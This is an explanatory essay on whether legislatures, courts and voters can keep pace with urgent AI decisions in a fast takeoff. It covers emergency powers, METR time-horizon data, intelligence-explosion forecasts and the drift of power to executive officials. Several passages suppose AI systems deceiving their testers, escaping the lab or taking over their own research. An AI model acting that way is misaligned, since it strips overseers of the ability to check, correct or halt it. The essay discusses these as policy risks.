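# Whether democratic deliberation can keep pace with decisions during a fast AI takeoff

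## What does it mean for democratic deliberation to keep pace with AI?

Democratic deliberation is public reasoning by citizens and their representatives that can change a decision before it is final. It takes time because bills need hearings and votes, lawsuits need briefs and appeals, and voters need to learn about an issue before they can debate it. Some researchers expect AI to eventually improve so quickly that a government would face large decisions, some irreversible, every few weeks. They disagree about whether legislatures, courts and the public could still shape those decisions, or whether a handful of officials would make them alone. Most of the writing on this question concerns the United States.

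In one hypothetical case, a government directs the country's most advanced AI project, and only a few hundred people know that its newest system exists. Testers report that the system may be deceiving them, but the evidence is mixed, and a rival country is about two months behind. A senior official has until the end of the week to decide whether to halt training. Halting could give away the lead, but continuing could leave the government with a system that nobody can stop. No legislative committee has discussed the matter because none knows about it.

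*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a similar case. Researchers at an invented company, OpenBrain, suspect that their system Agent-4 is working against them. The public first hears of Agent-4 when a whistleblower leaks a memo to a newspaper, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees, which hears the case for and against a halt. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, while Congress passes some payments for displaced workers. The story is not evidence of how real officials would behave, and the group does not endorse many of the choices in either ending. Still, it illustrates the problem, because Congress and the press are active throughout, but ten people on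 a committee that no statute created make the decision.

### The basic terms

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years, not decades. The main reason to expect a fast one is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms make better AI researchers, and the cycle repeats, producing rapid progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the gains shrink, for example from a doubling in the first generation to one and a half times in the next, the rapid progress fades.

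Private companies build most of today's frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. In a government AI project, a national government would run or direct the effort to build the most advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The president might create such a project through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept national defense contracts, but experts dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

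Whether such a project would be wise is a separate question. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively argues against centralization because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives reasons to prefer a project led by a coalition of democratic governments under interim, time-bound arrangements, if one takes seriously the prospect that the first such project becomes a world government.

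Executive officials are the president or prime minister, ministers, and the agency heads and staff who answer to them. Accountability is their duty to explain a decision to people who can reverse it or penalize them for it. Lock-in is a situation that later decisions can't practically reverse. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and no later law will get every copy back.

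### Four senses of "keeping pace"

People who say democracy can or cannot keep pace with AI often use different tests. There are at least four, and the halted training run could pass some and fail others.

| What "keeping pace" could mean | What it would look like in the case of the training run |
|---|---|
| The legislature votes before the decision | Legislators debate whether to halt the training, and the official carries out the result |
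| The legislature set the rules beforehand | An earlier law requires a halt when testers find signs of deception, and names who may restart the training |
| The legislature or a court can reverse the decision afterwards | Legislators overrule the official, or a court finds that the official had no authority |
| Voters can punish the decision at the next election | Voters learn what happened and remove the president or the party responsible |

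A fast takeoff most directly threatens the vote held before a decision. Legislatures sometimes pass a bill within days, but their members first have to know that there is a question and understand it well enough to disagree about it. Secrecy keeps them from knowing about the question, and a short deadline leaves them little time to understand it.

Whether legislators can reverse an official's decision afterwards depends less on how fast they act than on whether its effects can still be undone. Review after the fact protects the public better against a timid official than against a reckless one. If the official halts the training and legislators think this was a mistake, they can have it restarted next month, though the delay matters a lot if the rival has overtaken by then. If the official continues and the system escapes control, legislators may have no way to undo the damage.

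Congressional elections are held every two years, so a government that made one large AI decision every three weeks would make about thirty-five between elections. Voters could punish only the decisions they found out about, and if the president was in a second term, the penalty would fall on the party because the president could not run again.

Rules that the legislature sets beforehand are the least exposed to a fast takeoff, because legislators deliberate while they still have time. Such rules take two forms. A standing rule is a law already in force that forbids, limits or ends an official action without a new vote. A pre-authorization is a law that lets officials take stated actions once a stated condition is met. The condition that brings either one into effect is its trigger. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a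 similar arrangement for a government project, with risk thresholds beyond which development must stop and a board to which Congress gives legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. The board's members would be unelected technical experts, so the democratic part of the arrangement is the earlier vote in Congress. How much democratic control that vote provides depends on how well Congress foresaw the situation.

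Power matters as well as timing, because a public process can finish on time and still have no authority over the decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks arrangements by how much power a decision-maker has handed over. At level zero, one authority decides alone. At level one, a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, only informs that authority. By level three, the results of the process are binding, and at level four the authority commits in advance to start a binding process automatically when a given condition is met. For the official with a week to decide, an assembly at level one would be only one more source of advice.

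### The American institutions

Congress makes federal law and controls federal spending. Its spending power gives it less control over frontier AI than over an aircraft carrier, because private companies fund so much of the work. Congress's ability to oversee the executive is also limited. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI and the administrative state, describes committee staff as overstretched, unable to match the expertise of agency specialists, and reliant on records whose production the agencies mostly control.

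Presidents act on their own mainly through executive orders, which are written directives that shape policy. The Constitution does not mention these orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but lawyers accept that power as inherent in the presidency, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021). The Supreme Court limited the power in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* cites Justice Black's opinion that the power to issue an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Executive action has been the usual route for AI policy. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* observes that the Biden and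 Trump administrations both relied on it extensively.

The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, but Congress has granted many by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* describes these as standby powers, dormant until the president formally declares a national emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted 123 powers that such a declaration may make available, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. The 123 are pre-authorizations with an unusual trigger, because the president, who gains the powers, also decides whether there is an emergency.

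Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the measure, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The Brennan Center gives the example of the wall on the southern border. Congress refused the money for it, and President Trump declared an emergency to obtain it. Congress then voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the measure, which kept the emergency in place. Legislators have seldom tried to end emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congress made no attempt before 2023 to end any emergency that invoked that act (IEEPA), which gives the president sweeping control over economic transactions.

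Classified briefings let officials tell a few legislators what they will not tell the public. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the law on covert action, meaning secret operations abroad. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can report only to the "Gang of Eight", who are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. The president can also act without prior notice and give the reasons later. After 180 days the president can keep withholding the report from the full committees by notifying the eight that the circumstances persist, so Congress as a whole could remain uninformed indefinitely. This law might cover sabotage of a rival's data center and would not cover a halt to training at home. It is still a fair guide to what a briefing can achieve, since eight people bound to secrecy can object in private but cannot hold a debate.

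Judicial review, the power of courts to strike down unlawful government action, begins only when someone with a legal stake sues, which again requires that someone knows about the action. It can also be slow. President Trump first imposed the "reciprocal" tariffs under IEEPA in April 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court held 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that the act did not authorize them. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The Court ruled against the president on a policy that mattered to him, but only after more than ten months. Courts can move faster (the steel ruling came about eight weeks after Truman's order), and a government can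 refund a tariff, but it has no comparable remedy for a model that has already escaped.

In a parliamentary system, the legislature can remove the prime minister without waiting for an election, though the governing party usually controls both the legislature and the ministries.

### The claim and its rival

The central claim in this debate is that when decisions are made very quickly, the procedures of public accountability continue but lose their effect. Hearings, court rulings and elections still happen, but only after the outcome is fixed. Officials still explain themselves, but to people who can no longer reverse the decision and can't penalize them for it until years later.

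This worry is older than the debate about AI. Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, argued that high speed unbalances the separation of powers, because its designers meant the executive to act quickly and legislatures and courts to be more deliberate. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* concludes that the result is rule by a small group of ruling-party politicians, who push parliaments and courts aside for slowing things down. Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, defends "articulated governance", in which lawmaking, administration and judging remain distinct, against "compressed undifferentiated exercises of power". Keeping them distinct means that a person facing the power of the state meets it in stages and can object at each. Forethought applies the worry to AI by comparing a tenfold speedup in technology to leaving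 technology at its old speed and letting everyone stay awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The older theory is more suggestive than proven. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on democracy and speed, van Kersbergen credits it with a rich account of high-speed society but says it "lacks causal and empirical precision". Legislatures have also survived more than 150 years of the acceleration it describes, through railways, telegraphs and computers.

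On the rival view, ordinary institutions will cope because takeoff will be slow enough or the rules good enough. Forethought, from the other camp, gives some support to the hope about pace. In March 2025 it put the chance that AI research would set off an accelerating software loop at only about even, although it expected very rapid technological change without one. As for rules, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, calls the choice between speed and democracy a false binary in the essay *The 30-Day problem*. Under Enow's proposal, elected representatives would set broad limits, standing expert bodies would make quick technical decisions within them, and audits would follow. The European Union's AI Act already works partly in this way, since it sets requirements for each category of risk instead of approving each system separately.

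Enow's examples come from procurement and product regulation, where the task is to cut a process of months or years down to weeks. In a fast takeoff, even a process that takes weeks would need to be shortened. The plan also needs legislators who can foresee what the limits should be. *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (Scheuerman, 2002) argues that rapid change makes lasting constitutional rules harder to write and favors ways of adapting them that involve little popular participation. If that also applies to AI law, the rival view's two hopes are not independent, because a faster takeoff would force legislators to rewrite their rules sooner and leave them less time to do it.

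## How fast could decisions come, and which could not wait?

The hope that ordinary institutions will cope depends partly on takeoff being slow. Forecasters now have more data on how quickly AI is improving than Forethought had in March 2025, because several AI companies and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published much more of it by the end of 2026. But nobody has counted how many government decisions a given amount of improvement produces, so any estimate of that number still rests on argument.

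### What the 2026 data measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and record how long each one takes. They have an AI model attempt every task several times, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length describes how hard the task is, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

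*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best public models doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) put the uncertainty about human completion times back into the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much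 easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour the scale is more even, so the doublings since early 2025 are fairly comparable.

The choice of tasks matters more. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with a clear test of success. METR's latest update added some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but the 3.6-month figure doesn't describe those tasks.

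Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, to encourage developers to agree on a common measure of progress (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

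The steep line might be the start of a feedback loop, or it might be a one-time catch-up. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the line should flatten. Thirteen models from one company aren't enough to show which explanation is right. The loss also reflects only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

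The most direct evidence for an intelligence explosion would be AI speeding up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The estimate may still be right, but a legislator who reads the public version can't check it.

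The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts largely because of that report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

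These are judgments drawn from several calculations. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress points to July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. An extrapolation of self-reported productivity gains points to the middle of 2028. The group's own simulation, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. The methods overlap in what they rely on, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive simulation had put the chance of the speedup implied by METR's report at under 4%, and the group is still unsure where its model went wrong.

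### A century of technology in a decade

Faster AI research would matter more to legislators if it also sped up other technology. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion that it would speed up technology in general, enough to fit a century of progress into less than ten years.

The argument starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let each unit of it do about ten times as much work, so AI research effort can grow about 25-fold a year. This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the research. But if AI came to contribute as much as all human researchers combined, another year of growth at the same rate would make its contribution 25 times as large and total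 research effort about 13 times as large.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow by another factor of 10,000 or so before they meet limits such as the supply of electricity, and algorithms to become about 1,000 times more efficient. Spread over a decade, that is about a fivefold gain each year, half the recent pace, but they still think it would be enough. Critics focus on whether more research effort would produce more technology, which isn't guaranteed.

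Forethought illustrates this compression by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In this version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and a Soviet officer has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks."

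If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The danger in the thought experiment comes from what doesn't speed up, including human thought and what Forethought calls the "rigid schedules" of many institutions. Voters would still elect the US House of Representatives every two years, for instance, but they would have to judge each Congress on how it handled twenty years of technological change.

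Unlike officials in 1926, officials in a takeoff would have AI to help them, so the analogy has a weakness that favors the optimists. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast decisions could be made.

### How long legislation takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months later. Many of its obligations took effect after that. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about halfway through, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

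American states have been quicker. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. But the same senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took about 23 months.

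If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6 over *m* months. The table shows this growth during responses of different lengths and compares them with Forethought's tenfold speedup.

| Response | Months | Growth in time horizon | Ordinary years of technological progress, at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast statute | 6 | About 3-fold | 5 |
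| SB 53, from introduction to force | 12 | About 10-fold | 10 |
| A slower statute | 18 | 32-fold | 15 |
| California, counting the vetoed bill | 23 | More than 80-fold | 19 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 | More than 1,800-fold | 33 |

Starting from 27 hours, a threefold rise would bring the horizon to about two weeks of one person's full-time work, and a 32-fold rise would bring it to more than five months. A legislature could start drafting rules for systems with a two-week horizon and finish when systems with a five-month horizon were in use.

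These figures extrapolate a trend. The last row in particular illustrates how exponents behave and is not a forecast. Small errors in the doubling time compound. If the true doubling time were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the 32-fold rise would instead be about 23-fold or 47-fold, respectively.

Time horizon also doesn't measure political urgency. Models could become 32 times better at long software tasks without requiring a new government decision, but a small improvement could require one overnight if it let a model copy itself out of the laboratory. Some responses don't need a new law, because agencies can act under existing ones, and legislatures have passed emergency statutes within days. The arithmetic does support the narrower claim that a law written around the abilities of one generation of models is likely to be out of date by the time it applies.

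### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for expecting a slower pace in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies but remained under their control. They reject the view of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species.

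Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products from them, and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own speed. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but a hospital then has to find out whether it works on its own patients, change how its staff do their jobs, and settle who is liable for mistakes. Similarly, factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades too. Adoption should be slowest where errors are most dangerous, because regulators and users there demand evidence that takes time to gather.

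If they are right, ordinary legislation has time to work. Legislators would see the effects of AI in one industry before it spread to others, and could correct their mistakes.

The argument that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was underwhelming that they may have misunderstood the argument, and add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. A rising time horizon can't refute their claim by itself, because it concerns methods, and their claim is mostly about what happens after methods improve.

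Narayanan has since applied the argument to AI research itself, in response to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research and development AI now does. He argues that delegating a task to AI is far from automating it, and that there are several more steps between automated tasks and faster progress, and between faster progress and an intelligence explosion. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. It remains unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over, which would leave a human bottleneck. He welcomes that bottleneck because it gives people a chance to oversee what AI is doing.

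Two further bottlenecks could slow AI progress itself: the time experiments take and the computing power they need. Forethought concedes the first for fields such as particle physics and drug development, where it expects much smaller gains than in mathematics or computer science. AI research also depends on experiments. If AI supplies a million researchers while the number of chips stays the same, most of those researchers may spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

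The 2026 data bear most directly on the part of the dispute about a shortage of chips. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labor, that labor adds to the total research effort, and the added effort produces more capable models. Some economists expect the loop to fail at the second step, because labor achieves little without matching computing power. Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest form of this view, because the gain came from labor and the growth of computing power hadn't accelerated. A shortage could still arrive later, which he thinks was always the most plausible version of the view. Some better algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, which would make progress depend on the supply of chips.

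His position is between the two camps. The report strongly persuaded him that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that progress will then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed by the same report, stressing that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

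Skeptics cite other data from the same months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own internal work. For September 2026, the projection implied that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of roughly 9 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is widening.

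Naam attributes this large gap to benchmarks favoring tidy tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real work is messy. METR agrees about the direction of the effect, having found that models score substantially lower when people grade the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Naam's critics reply that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, that the projection relies on a questionable index, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The last reply is hard to test because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

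Work from the research group Epoch AI fits Naam's account. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. Epoch AI did find in a separate analysis that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but all were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, asked about METR's update, told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

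The AI Futures Project could accept most of these findings. Programming and mathematics make up much of AI research, so an acceleration confined to them might be enough to start an intelligence explosion. The speedup METR estimated at Anthropic also occurred even though the models lacked judgment. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether human judgment will keep limiting the pace once AI does everything else. The time horizon can't show which side is right. A second and third year of measurements like the one at Anthropic, with fewer redactions, would be better evidence.

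Some bottlenecks would help democratic deliberation more than others. Slow adoption gives legislators time to deal with unemployment, medical AI or the effects on schools. It doesn't help an official who must decide on a training run by the end of the week, because that decision comes before anyone outside the project has adopted anything. Only a limit on research itself, such as scarce chips, slow experiments or the need for human judgment, would give the official more time. The pace could be a problem even well short of an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated further. At twice the speed, a process as long as the EU's would span six and a half years of progress at the old rate.

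### Sorting decisions by urgency and reversibility

Even in the fastest takeoff, many decisions could wait for a vote. Whether a decision can wait depends on how much harm the delay would do and whether anyone could undo the choice later. An urgent decision that is easy to undo can go to an official, with legislators reviewing it afterwards. If a decision is hard to undo but not urgent, legislators have no reason to give up their vote. Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible pose the serious problem.

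| Decision | What a few months' delay could cost | Whether anyone could undo it later |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run | A great deal, if the system is already deceiving its testers | Yes, by restarting it, though a rival may have caught up |
| Answering a theft of model weights | A great deal for closing the breach, usually much less for retaliation | New security measures, yes; an attack on the thief, no |
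| Handing AI research to AI | Part of a lead over rivals | Yes at first, but less easily as people lose track of the work |
| Military use | Anything from nothing to a lost battle | A purchase, often; a strike, no |
| Releasing a model | Revenue, and whatever users would have gained | Yes, if the developer runs it on its own servers; no, if it publishes the weights |
| Dividing the gains | Usually little | Yes, through later taxes, unless the winners can block them |

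Several of these involve more than one decision, and an official could use the urgent one to justify making the others too. After a theft of model weights, someone has to cut off the intruder's access within hours. But sabotaging the data center where the stolen copy is running risks war, and the case for deciding whether to do it the same night is much weaker, although it gets stronger if the thief can use the copy to catch up within weeks. Similarly, a commander under attack can't wait for a committee, but a government decides over months or years whether to let AI select targets at all.

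It is harder to say whether the decision to hand AI research over to AI could wait, because it may never look like a single decision. A company might raise the share of research done by AI from 60% to 70% and later to 80%, and could go back at any of those points. After enough of these increases, its human researchers may no longer understand the methods well enough to resume the work. Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, but he still identifies fully autonomous self-improvement as the point where humans could lose control. He thinks regulators would do better to target that closed loop than to limit computing power. The two camps are closer to agreement here than usual, and legislators could take up the question now, since nobody has to answer it within a week.

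Dividing the gains looks like the easiest decision to postpone. Legislatures often revise taxes and benefits, and they would know more about the size of the gains if they waited. Forethought's general reason for deferring such questions is that aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people that does what its developers intend) could help solve them. That reasoning applies only to problems that arise after such systems exist and need no earlier groundwork, so it excludes dangers that arrive sooner, including new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also make an exception for reforming slow institutions and for agreements to share power after AGI, because they think both are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. They want early work on the rights of digital beings and on claims to resources in space for a similar reason.

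The exception for sharing power affects the last row of the table. A company or government that already holds most of the gains has little reason to accept a new division of them and may be strong enough to refuse. So while the tax rate can wait, the rules that ensure a later legislature can still set it probably can't.

### The three-month delay

The training run is the hardest case. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the United States to be racing China during an intelligence explosion and argues that a comfortable lead would let it spend some time making AI safe. The leading project might then face a decision about whether to halt for three months, using up some of that lead, to study a system that may be deceiving its testers.

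Whether a government has time to deliberate depends largely on the size of its lead. A three-month halt would reduce a twelve-month lead to nine months, and the government could use some of the halt to consult Congress. If the lead were only two months, the same halt would put the rival a month ahead. Nobody could be sure of the lead, because estimates of a rival's progress come from intelligence agencies and can be badly wrong.

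A halt is easier to undo than an AI's escape, but it could also have permanent consequences. If AI progress feeds on itself, a rival that pulls ahead during the halt might keep its lead for good. The official therefore can't decide on reversibility alone and has to compare the risks of halting and continuing.

Suppose the testers believe that three months of work would cut the chance of losing control of the system from 10% to 6%, while intelligence officers believe the halt would raise the chance of the rival pulling ahead for good from 20% to 50%. The halt would then lower the first risk by 4 percentage points and raise the second by 30, so it would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than seven and a half times as bad as the rival pulling ahead for good.

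The probabilities have to come from specialists with access to secret information, in the week when the question arises. The figure of seven and a half, for how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to let a rival government control it, is a value judgment that doesn't require a security clearance. Citizens and legislators could debate it years ahead, without knowing that any particular system exists, and write the result into law as a standing rule.

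Such a rule would still leave officials a lot of discretion. If legislators had decided that losing control was ten times as bad, the rule would require a halt under the numbers above. But an official who wanted to continue training would only need testers to report that three months of work would cut the risk by two points instead of four. That would raise the ratio required for a halt to fifteen, so the rule would allow training to continue.

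## Why would urgent decisions move to a few executive officials?

The official with a week to decide about the training run didn't have to seize that power, because nobody else knew about the system, understood it or could act in time. Several ordinary pressures could repeatedly put a few officials in this position, and most would do so even if no official wanted more power.

### How the shift would happen

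A president can act alone, whereas Congress needs a majority in two chambers and usually the president's signature. Once the president has acted, Congress needs those same majorities to change the decision. A Congress that would never have approved the decision may still lack the votes to undo it, especially over a veto.

AI could widen this advantage. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, imagines a foreign AI system probing the controls of the American electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. A US military system detects the intrusion in 30 milliseconds, selects a counterattack under rules that officials approved earlier, and disrupts the foreign military's networks within three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at 7:30, and congressional leaders later that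 day from CNN. In a case this fast, the people who wrote the rules make the decision instead of the president or Congress.

Officials classify a project because a rival might steal from it, but the secrecy also limits who can object. Rozenshtein uses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for a secret program that relies on AI even its designers can't fully explain. A legislator with clearance to see the program may still be unable to find out why the AI recommended an attack.

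Some people in Congress are briefed on what new models can do, but those briefings don't explain how the government makes decisions about them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to House committee staff in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Senator Mark Warner belongs to the Gang of Eight as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In August 2026, he and four other Democratic senators were still asking the administration for its standards for judging a model's national security risk, according to his office's press release, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

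Expertise also concentrates among the project's staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them. The staff who work with such a system learn what it can do, and the security staff who guard it learn some of this too. When an urgent question comes up, only these people can advise on it. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a legislator who gets access to models six months after the project's staff will be judging models with about a third of the newest system's time horizon.

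Officials also need a legal basis for what they do, and old statutes often provide one. Congress writes emergency laws in broad terms because it can't predict the next emergency. Government lawyers then argue that a new problem fits those terms, so the president can act without a new vote. Rozenshtein expects that within hours of an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, a president would invoke IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and their own constitutional authority. When the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, House members from both parties called it "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*).

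Rozenshtein adds that courts usually defer to presidents who cite national security, though he lists exceptions. A ruling against the IEEPA tariffs, one of his examples of emergency power, has since added another. If courts moved no faster than they did in that case, even a weak legal argument could last through the most important part of a fast takeoff.

Finally, legislators may not want to make the decision. A member who votes to halt the training run takes the blame if a rival pulls ahead, and one who votes to continue takes the blame if the system escapes. A member who never votes can criticize the president in either case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* makes a similar point about oversight in general, which legislators may avoid because it can hurt them politically or because they would rather blame agencies for unpopular results. The letters of 2026 show that many members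 want to know what the administration is doing, but they are weaker evidence that members want to share responsibility for it, because signing a letter is much less risky than voting on a particular model.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast of what will happen "whether we like it or not", although he also thinks the alternatives are worse. He expects a shock, such as a frightening demonstration or the discovery that China has infiltrated the leading laboratories, to persuade officials. The laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This might not involve outright nationalization, since he compares the likely arrangement to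 the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly. But in an intelligence explosion, he expects the situation to change every week for about a year, while officials make life-or-death choices using ambiguous data. Writing safety standards takes years, and he doubts that anyone could identify the right problems in advance. He concludes that the government will need a chain of command, as in a war.

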